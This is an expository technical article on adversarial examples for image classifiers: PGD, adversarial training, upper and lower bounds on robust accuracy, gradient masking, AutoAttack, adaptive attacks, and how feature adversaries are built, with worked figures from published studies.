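# Feature adversaries and the measured robustness of networks with only some layers adversarially trained

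## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and a network's layers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that random noise causes such errors far less readily than a change computed from the network itself.

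The main defence is adversarial training, in which a developer generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and trains it to classify them correctly. Attackers usually work from the network's output scores, and developers usually adjust all its weights. But either can also work on some of the network's layers separately from the rest.

### Layers and representations

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs using weights learned in training, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function.

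Cut the network after some chosen layer and it falls into two functions:

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

Here $\phi$ is everything up to the cut and $g$ is everything after it. The vector $\phi(x)$ of activations at the chosen layer is the representation of $x$ at that layer. A network therefore has a different representation of the same image for each place to cut. On the usual account, early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and later layers respond to whole objects or large parts of them.

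ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, have skip connections that carry activations past one or more layers. If a network is cut in the middle of a skip, $g$ needs more input than $\phi(x)$. Cutting between blocks avoids this. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) had to put a ResNet's layers in a single sequence for their experiments in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, and they call the position of the shortcut layers in it somewhat arbitrary.

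Since $g$ takes only $\phi(x)$ as input, a change to the image cannot alter the prediction unless it alters the representation. However, a large change in the representation can leave the prediction the same.

### The perturbation budget

With enough changes an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, and a classifier that then answers "truck" has made no mistake. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change an attack may make. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, the most common rule is

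$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The symbol on the left is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or max norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single value in the image. You and Lee (2025) say in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* that it is popular because, for a given $\epsilon$, it allows a wider range of perturbations than the other norms in use.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a split of 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values per image. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Software normally divides these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why the standard attack budget is written as 8/255.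 Within this budget, the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why a small change to an input can have a large effect. A linear unit multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 that is about $96m$, as much as taking 96 inputs of average weight from zero to full brightness. Random noise mostly cancels out, so if the weights are all of equal size, moving each value by $\epsilon$ in a random direction typically shifts the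 sum by less than $2m$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

### What the attacker knows

How much damage an attacker can do within the budget also depends on their access to the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has little or none and may only be able to query it and read its outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For the attacks described below, the important part of white-box access is knowing all the weights, which lets the attacker compute exactly how a small change to each pixel would affect the output.

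Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a system, but NIST studies the white-box case because it tests a system against a worst-case adversary. Researchers who measure robustness generally agree with this approach. Under NIST's definition, a white-box attacker also knows about any defence in place, so white-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which are those designed against a particular defence.

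### Projected gradient descent

To search for a harmful change, an attacker needs a number that says how badly the network is doing on an image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is also what most classifiers minimise in training. The network's logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ first go through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

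$$L(f(x), y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An example from Bakiskan and colleagues shows how loss differs from error. Suppose there are two classes and the second is correct. A network that outputs probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 is wrong, and so is one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01, but the loss is 0.7 for the first network and 4.6 for the second. An attacker who raises the loss is therefore pursuing an error only indirectly.

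The standard method of raising it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from optimisation, where one normally goes downhill; here the attacker climbs.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard. Starting from a point $x^0$ within the budget, the attacker repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

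The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each value in the image, which is positive if increasing that value slightly would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. Smaller steps follow the gradient more closely and are less likely to overshoot a good adversarial example, but the attack needs more of them.

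The projection $\Pi$ enforces the budget, which under the max norm means clipping each pixel value. With a budget of 8, if a value began at 120 and the steps have moved it to 130, the projection returns it to 128. Implementations also keep each value within the valid pixel range.

Bakiskan and colleagues used a common setting on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image. The other six let the attacker change direction, since the gradient may be different at the new image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image. Extra steps made the attack stronger against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, which classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM,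 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

PGD can start from the original image or from a random point within the budget. The loss has many separate peaks, and the starting point partly determines which one PGD climbs, so running it again from a new random point, called a restart, may reach a higher peak. To see how much restarts could gain, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The peaks were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. They measured only the cross-entropy loss at the output, on networks whose layers had all been trained in the same way.

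### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as one problem. With $\theta$ for all the network's weights, adversarial training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that makes the loss on this image as high as possible. The outer part is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. A network whose worst-case loss was close to zero on every image would have no adversarial examples within the budget.

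Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so trainers use PGD to approximate the solution. They take a batch of training images, run a few steps of PGD on each with the current weights, compute the loss on the changed images and adjust the weights to reduce it. They repeat this for each batch, making new adversarial examples because the old ones may not work on the updated weights. By a theorem of the mathematician John Danskin, adjusting the weights in this way lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the maxima are exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for the networks in use, but the loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

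Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per batch takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. Training on one-step attacks takes much less computation, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists the one-step attacks it trained on but loses its resistance to PGD.

Full adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool but noticeably less accurate on unchanged images, a trade-off common in this field. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (Walter, Stutz and Schiele, 2022) compared two versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The normally trained version misclassified 4.1% of unchanged test images and 99.8% of them under attack. The adversarially trained version misclassified 17.7% of the unchanged images and 58.4% under attack.

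Larger networks and better training recipes have improved on those figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 models listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Their measured robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after the attacks tried, averaged 53.4%. The best model reached 75.3% and classified 93.6% of unchanged images correctly. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, as did Walter and colleagues.

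Researchers still use the same tests. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses ten-step PGD to choose among saved versions of a network and AutoAttack for the final score. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and AutoAttack, again at 8/255.

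### Two choices in the standard recipe

Splitting the network into $g$ and $\phi$, each with its own weights, brings out two choices that the usual formula leaves implicit:

$$\min_{\theta_\phi,\, \theta_g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(g(\phi(x+\delta)), y) \right]$$

The inner attack's gradient passes back through every layer to the pixels, but the attack increases a loss defined on the final output, not on the representation $\phi(x+\delta)$ itself. The attacks in AutoAttack also use the network's final scores. With the same budget, an attacker could instead choose $\delta$ for its effect on the representation, for example to make it resemble the representation of another image. Such an attack is called a feature adversary.

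The other choice is which parameters to update in the outer step. Training normally updates $\theta_\phi$ and $\theta_g$ together, but a trainer could freeze one and update only the other on adversarial examples. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, and Bakiskan and colleagues did this to find out which layers are responsible for a network's weakness. Both groups tested the resulting networks with PGD on the output loss. Siddiqui and Breuel used 200 steps from a single start and noted that stronger attacks exist. The absolute numbers were not particularly important to them because they wanted to compare layers.

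Suppose a network has had only some of its layers trained on adversarial examples, and it holds up reasonably well under PGD and AutoAttack. An attack on its representations, with the same budget, might find errors that those tests missed if the other layers have weaknesses that the output loss does little to help an attacker find. But the usual attacks already follow gradients through those layers, so they may well find the same errors.

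## What an attack result says about true robustness

If an attack fools a network on half of the test images, the network is not robust on that half. A better attack might also succeed on some of the remaining images, so robustness there is harder to judge. The result's value as evidence of robustness depends on how thoroughly the attack searched and what it searched for.

### Upper and lower bounds

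Take $N$ test images, where image $x_i$ belongs to class $y_i$. True robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta) \text{ gives } y_i \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\,\}$$

An attack $A$ tries only some of these perturbations and settles on one for each image, $\delta_A(x_i)$. Measured robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly:

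$$M_A = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta_A(x_i)) \text{ gives } y_i\,\}$$

It takes two lines to prove how they are related:

1. If the network classifies an image correctly under every allowed perturbation, it does so under the one that $A$ chose.
2. Every image that counts towards $R$ therefore also counts towards $M_A$, so $R \le M_A$.

Any attack that stays within the budget gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and so a lower bound on the error rate under the worst allowed perturbations. Even an attack that changes nothing gives a valid but very loose upper bound, the accuracy on unchanged images. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking every perturbation is computationally intractable in general, so researchers have to settle for an upper bound and try to tighten it.

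The lowest accuracy that any attack has reached is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, though people often call it a "lower bound". If the best attack so far leaves 50% of images correctly classified, the true figure could be 50%, 30% or zero. Only a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction on a given image, can give a lower bound. A network with certified correct predictions on 40% of its test images has a true robust accuracy of at least 40%.

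Having both a lower and an upper bound can sometimes narrow the true figure to a small range. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a network for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, that had a certified lower bound of 93.32%. Their attacks reduced the upper bound from the 96.38% reported by the network's developers to 93.96%, which leaves a range of 0.64 points. For most adversarially trained networks, researchers have only the upper bound. Certificates take a lot of computation, and Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that defences with provable guarantees could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

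### The worst case on each image

Suppose someone runs four attacks on the same 1,000 images. The numbers here are invented:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| PGD with 20 steps | 500 |
| PGD with 1,000 steps | 470 |
| Targeted attack | 460 |
| Feature adversary | 465 |
| All four (images that survive every attack) | 440 |

Each row gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The lowest bound from a single attack is 46%, but the figure to report is 44%, because one successful attack is enough to show that an image is not robust. The targeted attack failed on 460 images, but at least one other attack succeeded on 20 of them.

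The table does not show how much the feature adversary contributed, because it does not report how many images survived the other three attacks. That number could be anything from 440 to 460, so the feature adversary may have found as many as 20 errors that the others missed, or none. Its own score of 46.5% looks good next to that of PGD with 20 steps, but that comparison does not show how many errors only the feature adversary found.

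The 1,000 images are also a sample. For these particular images, 44% is an upper bound with no uncertainty. As an estimate for other images of the same kind, it has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 percentage points, so a new sample might easily give 42% or 46%. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images the error would be about 0.5 points. Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise than this suggests, since only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Sampling error can also go in either direction, while a weak attack can only make the network look better than it is.

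A combination of attacks can fool a network on noticeably more images than the strongest single attack. On one CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang, the strongest of Croce and Hein's four attacks left 29.10% of images correctly classified, and the four together left 26.93%.

### More steps and more restarts

The cheapest way to strengthen PGD is to let it run for longer, and some defences do not survive even that. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, tested several defences on 200 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them, IG-Norm, trains a network so that small changes to an image do not alter which pixels it relies on. Under PGD its accuracy changed as follows, with an ordinary adversarially trained network for comparison:

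| PGD steps | IG-Norm | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.890 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.890 |

After ten steps the two networks look about equally robust. After a hundred, IG-Norm has almost nothing left.

A small step size may explain this result. Boopathy and colleagues used steps of 0.01 when they trained networks on MNIST. If they also used them for this test and started from the original image, ten steps could change a pixel by at most 0.1, a third of the budget. This fits another of their results, in which IG-Norm had an accuracy of 0.895 under 200 steps with a budget of only 0.1. The number of steps is therefore little guide to an attack's strength unless the step size is also known.

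Other networks reach a plateau. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a network in the ordinary way on altered CIFAR-10 images, which they had built to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. The result was surprisingly robust, so they attacked it harder. They increased the number of PGD steps up to 2,500, tried many step sizes and ran 1,000 steps with a different loss. Accuracy levelled off at 48.27% for both losses. (Their budget was 0.25 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the number is not comparable with results at 8/255.)

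A plateau like this is good evidence that more of the same attack will not help, but it does not prove that the surviving images are robust. Doldo and colleagues found one reason why it doesn't. Each step of basic PGD depends only on the current image, so if the attack ever returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same sequence of steps forever.

This happens easily with a fixed step size. Suppose PGD with a budget of 8 and a step of 2 has pushed nearly every pixel value to the edge of the budget, and the loss would be highest if one remaining value were 7 above its original level. The gradient for that value points up at 6 and down at 8, so PGD can alternate between these two images for thousands of steps without reaching 7.

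Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on twelve adversarially robust networks. When the attack succeeded, it usually did so within two or three steps. On a large CIFAR-100 network, half of the images that survived had entered a cycle by step 34, so nearly all of the remaining steps were wasted on them. The network's accuracy after 1,000 steps was 48.19%. PGD rarely cycled on two of the other networks, so cycling is not the only way it can get stuck.

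When Doldo and colleagues made PGD jump to a new random starting point each time it entered a cycle, accuracy on the CIFAR-100 network fell only slightly, from a plateau of 48.19% to 47.85%. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports a targeted attack that lowered accuracy to 42.70% on what appears to be the same network, since the design and the 75.22% accuracy on unchanged images both match. If so, the plateau overstated the network's robustness by at least 5.49 points.

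The loss during the attack is not a reliable guide to robustness either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, and their gradients changed direction by similar amounts between steps, but one network was much more robust.

### Gradient masking

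PGD can also fail when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient does not lead to them. This is called gradient masking. Some defences cause it on purpose, and others by accident.

An extreme case is SABRE, a defence that processes each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its developers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that their test code replaced the gradient of the processing step with a crude approximation, although the real gradient was available. Fixing that one line reduced accuracy to 0%. The developers released three more versions, and Carlini broke each one. One version rounded its inputs, which made the gradient zero everywhere, so Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test.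 In the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini stepped in the opposite direction and reduced it to 4%.

Some warning signs are visible without access to the code:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- The network is more accurate under attack than on unchanged inputs. On a speech dataset, SABRE's developers reported 83.57% without an attack and 95.40% under PGD with seven steps.
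- Accuracy stays well above chance at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn any image into plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. SABRE's reported accuracy was about 93%.

Each of these signs suggests that a test is faulty, but a test can be faulty without them. The CIFAR-100 network in the previous section showed none of SABRE's problems, and PGD still overestimated its robustness.

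Masking does not require any unusual component. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0 and every term nearly vanishes. A network can reach this state merely by having large logits. With two classes and logits of 3 and 1, the correct class gets a probability of 0.88. If both logits are ten times larger, the prediction is the same but the probability is 0.999999998. With even larger logits, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stops moving.

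Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly all the entries of its gradient were zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss was almost completely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a positive constant, which doesn't change any prediction, made the attack far more effective.

### Margin losses and targeted attacks

Cross-entropy also measures error only indirectly. With ten classes, the loss can be higher on an image that the network gets right than on one it gets wrong. If the correct class has a probability of 0.2 and the other nine have about 0.089 each, the network is right but the loss is 1.6. If the correct class has 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the network is wrong but the loss is only 0.8. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image, even though the network misclassifies only the second.

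A margin loss avoids this by comparing the correct class with its strongest rival. The usual one, which comes from Carlini and Wagner, is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong. However, it still grows and shrinks with the size of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$, and called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

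$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the correct class has the largest, the CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the CW loss to −20 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.4.

The choice of loss matters more than most refinements of PGD. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step version that Croce and Hein tried reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the CW loss. Their improved version of PGD, when it kept cross-entropy, lowered accuracy by less than one additional point.

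An attacker can also choose which wrong class to aim for. A targeted attack replaces the highest-scoring wrong class in the margin with a chosen class $t$ and tries to raise $z_t$ above $z_y$. A multi-targeted attack does this for several classes in turn and succeeds if any attempt produces an error. An untargeted attack aims for whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The gap between that class and the correct one may shrink quickly and then stop shrinking, even when another class could have overtaken the correct one.

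In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons. The gap was usually between one and four points but reached 12.5 on one network. Extra computation explains little of the gap, since the untargeted attack had five restarts and the targeted attack made one attempt at each of nine classes.

Targeted attacks take much longer than a single untargeted run. On a CIFAR-10 network, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured robustness of 70.28% in about four and a half minutes with an untargeted cross-entropy attack, and 67.29% in 32 minutes with a targeted one. Their hybrid attack uses cross-entropy for its initial direction, then a few extra steps, then the DLR loss. It measured 67.44% in the same time as the cross-entropy attack, so it suits frequent checks during research, though a final evaluation should still include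 the targeted runs.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined these ideas in AutoAttack, which counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks succeeds:

- APGD (Auto-PGD) with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps on each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error instead of raising a loss within a fixed budget. It also has nine target classes.
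- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. In the earlier example of a pixel value alternating between 6 and 8, halving the step from 2 to 1 would let the attack reach 7.

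Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD often beats APGD, but their APGD results look too weak. They report 69.35% accuracy for a network by Carmon and colleagues under APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts, whereas Croce and Hein measured 61.74% with a single run of 100 steps.

The next table shows why AutoAttack needs different kinds of attack. It gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 or close to it. The networks are by Carmon, by Atzmon, by Wang and Zhang, and by Xiao and colleagues, whose network uses an unusual activation function. The numbers are percentages of images classified correctly.

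| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

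FAB failed completely on Xiao's network, where Square Attack did best, and the cross-entropy attack was nearly useless on Atzmon's. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published result, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each.

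On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the targeted attack alone lowers accuracy nearly as much as the full set of attacks. For four of the five most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, adding the other three attacks lowered accuracy by only another 0.01 or 0.02 points. Al-Najjar and Jelasity likewise found that adding an untargeted attack to a targeted one usually changed accuracy by a few hundredths of a point. The gain can be larger when the first attack is not multi-targeted. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies 0.2 to 0.5 points lower with AutoAttack than with GAMA-PGD, another strong gradient-based attack. A new kind of attack that lowers accuracy several points more than PGD does may therefore barely improve on AutoAttack.

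AutoAttack's limit of nine target classes covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) chose targets by dividing the gap between the scores of the correct class and a candidate class by the size of the gradient of that gap. This estimates how far the image must move before the network picks the candidate. A class with a low score can be a good target if its score rises quickly as the image changes. On one ImageNet image, the attack succeeded with the class that had the 52nd-highest score. In their tests, this method broke every image that AutoAttack broke and some others, in about a fifth of the time.

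According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard covers more than 120 defended networks and lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each. The two can differ because other researchers may find a stronger attack on a particular network.

Doldo and colleagues, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity, were still testing faster attacks on RobustBench networks in 2025 and 2026. With 1,000 steps of PGD, Doldo and colleagues got results within 3 points of the leaderboard's on CIFAR-10, within 7 on CIFAR-100 and, with one exception, within 1 on ImageNet. PGD alone is therefore a reasonable first check, but not accurate enough to rank networks that differ by only one or two points.

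### Adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It runs the same procedure on every network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. SABRE's developers claimed robustness to adaptive attacks because AutoAttack had done no better than PGD. Carlini objected that they had not tried an adaptive attack.

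Even researchers who do try often stop too early. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with some kind of adaptive evaluation. They broke every one, using only well-known techniques. Their main advice is to keep the attack simple, as close as possible to gradient descent on a suitable loss, and to add complexity only when that fails. They also recommend that attackers:

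- attack the whole defence, including any processing of the input, if gradients can pass through it;
- find the parts that matter most and target those;
- change the objective if another one is easier to optimise, for example by using a targeted attack or a feature adversary;
- make sure that a higher loss really means a stronger attack;
- try different ways of optimising the loss, including methods without gradients;
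- use a strong attack during adversarial training, because a network trained on weak attacks may not resist better ones.

Xiao's network shows how far an attack result can be from true robustness. In each layer, it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is of little use. Xiao and colleagues had claimed 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. AutoAttack had left 18.50% on a similar network, a valid upper bound that was far below the original claim but still far above the true accuracy.

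A network with only some layers adversarially trained is a much simpler target because it has no extra components at test time, so ordinary PGD already attacks the whole defence. Gradient masking is less of a concern than with SABRE or Xiao's network, though large logits can still cause it. The advice to target the parts that matter most suggests targeting the layers that adversarial training left unchanged, for example with a feature adversary.

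For a feature adversary, a higher loss does not necessarily mean a stronger attack. A representation can change a great deal while the prediction stays the same, so only errors in the final prediction count as evidence against robustness. To show that the new objective matters, a researcher would also have to give ordinary attacks the same extra steps and restarts, since almost any additional attempt can find a few more errors.

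## How a feature adversary is built

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that a barely visible change to one image can make a network's representation of it resemble that of an unrelated image. They called the altered images feature adversaries. In one example, an altered photo of a car looked unchanged to a person but produced almost the same activations as a photo of a dog.

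### Matching a guide

The attacker picks a source image $x$, a guide image $x_g$ and a layer, then looks for the allowed change that brings the two representations closest together:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_g)\|_2^2$$

The attack minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of activations. The formula includes neither a class label nor $g$, the part of the network after the chosen layer, so any misclassification of the new image is a side effect of matching the activations.

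A perfect match would guarantee the side effect, because $g$ would receive the same input for both images and would have to give the same answer. A close match can be enough. Suppose the chosen layer is the last one before the logits, so that the logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the activations with weights $w_c$. Let $r$ be the remaining difference between the two representations. If the guide's class $a$ leads another class $b$ by a margin $m_b$ on the guide image, its lead on the adversarial image is

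$$m_b + (w_a - w_b)\cdot r \;\ge\; m_b - \|w_a - w_b\|_2\,\|r\|_2$$

The network therefore predicts the guide's class whenever $\|r\|_2$ is smaller than $m_b / \|w_a - w_b\|_2$ for every other class $b$. Earlier layers have no such simple threshold, because the layers after them can amplify or shrink the difference. The guide must also come from a different class, or even a perfect match would produce no error.

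### From L-BFGS to PGD

Sabour and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that accepts a lower and an upper limit for each variable. A max-norm budget consists of exactly such limits, one pair per pixel value. The procedure works as follows:

1. Set the limits for each pixel value to $\epsilon$ below and $\epsilon$ above its value in the source image.
2. Run the current image through the network as far as the chosen layer, and compute the distance to the guide's representation and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
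3. Compare the most recent gradients to estimate how the gradient itself is changing, and use this to choose a direction.
4. Search along that direction for an image with a smaller distance, keeping every value within its limits.
5. Repeat from step 2 until progress stops or the attack reaches its maximum number of iterations, which was 500 in one of their experiments.

Later researchers found this too slow and switched to simpler gradient steps. The PGD version is

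$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \|\phi(x^t) - \phi(x_g)\|_2^2\right)\right)$$

It differs from ordinary PGD in its loss and in the minus sign, which is there because the attacker now wants the number to fall. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$2\,J(x^t)^\top\left(\phi(x^t) - \phi(x_g)\right)$$

where $J$ holds the derivative of each activation with respect to each pixel value. In each step, the attacker subtracts the guide's representation from the current one, passes the difference back through the early layers to the pixels, then steps and clips as in ordinary PGD. The later layers are needed only at the end, to check whether the prediction is wrong.

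Two software libraries made the attack easy to run. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with four settings: the budget, the step size, the number of steps and the layer. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also offers random starts and can match several layers at once. A worked example for the toolbox, *Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch*, takes 32 pairs of handwritten digits from different classes and runs 100 steps of size 1/255 with a budget of 35/255.

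The toolbox can also use other optimisers, but it then replaces the hard limit with a penalty on large changes. A better match can outweigh the penalty, so the change to the image can exceed the budget. Anyone who counts such images towards measured robust accuracy has to check first that the changes are within the budget.

### How close the match gets

Sabour and colleagues mainly studied Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, usually with a budget of 10/255. They divided the distance between the adversarial image and the guide by the distance between the source and the guide, so a ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. The table gives average ratios for a convolutional layer near the input (Conv2) and for the last layer before the logits (FC7). The last column is for a copy of the network with random weights.

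| Budget | Conv2 | FC7 | FC7, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10/255 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15/255 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 20/255 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 25/255 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

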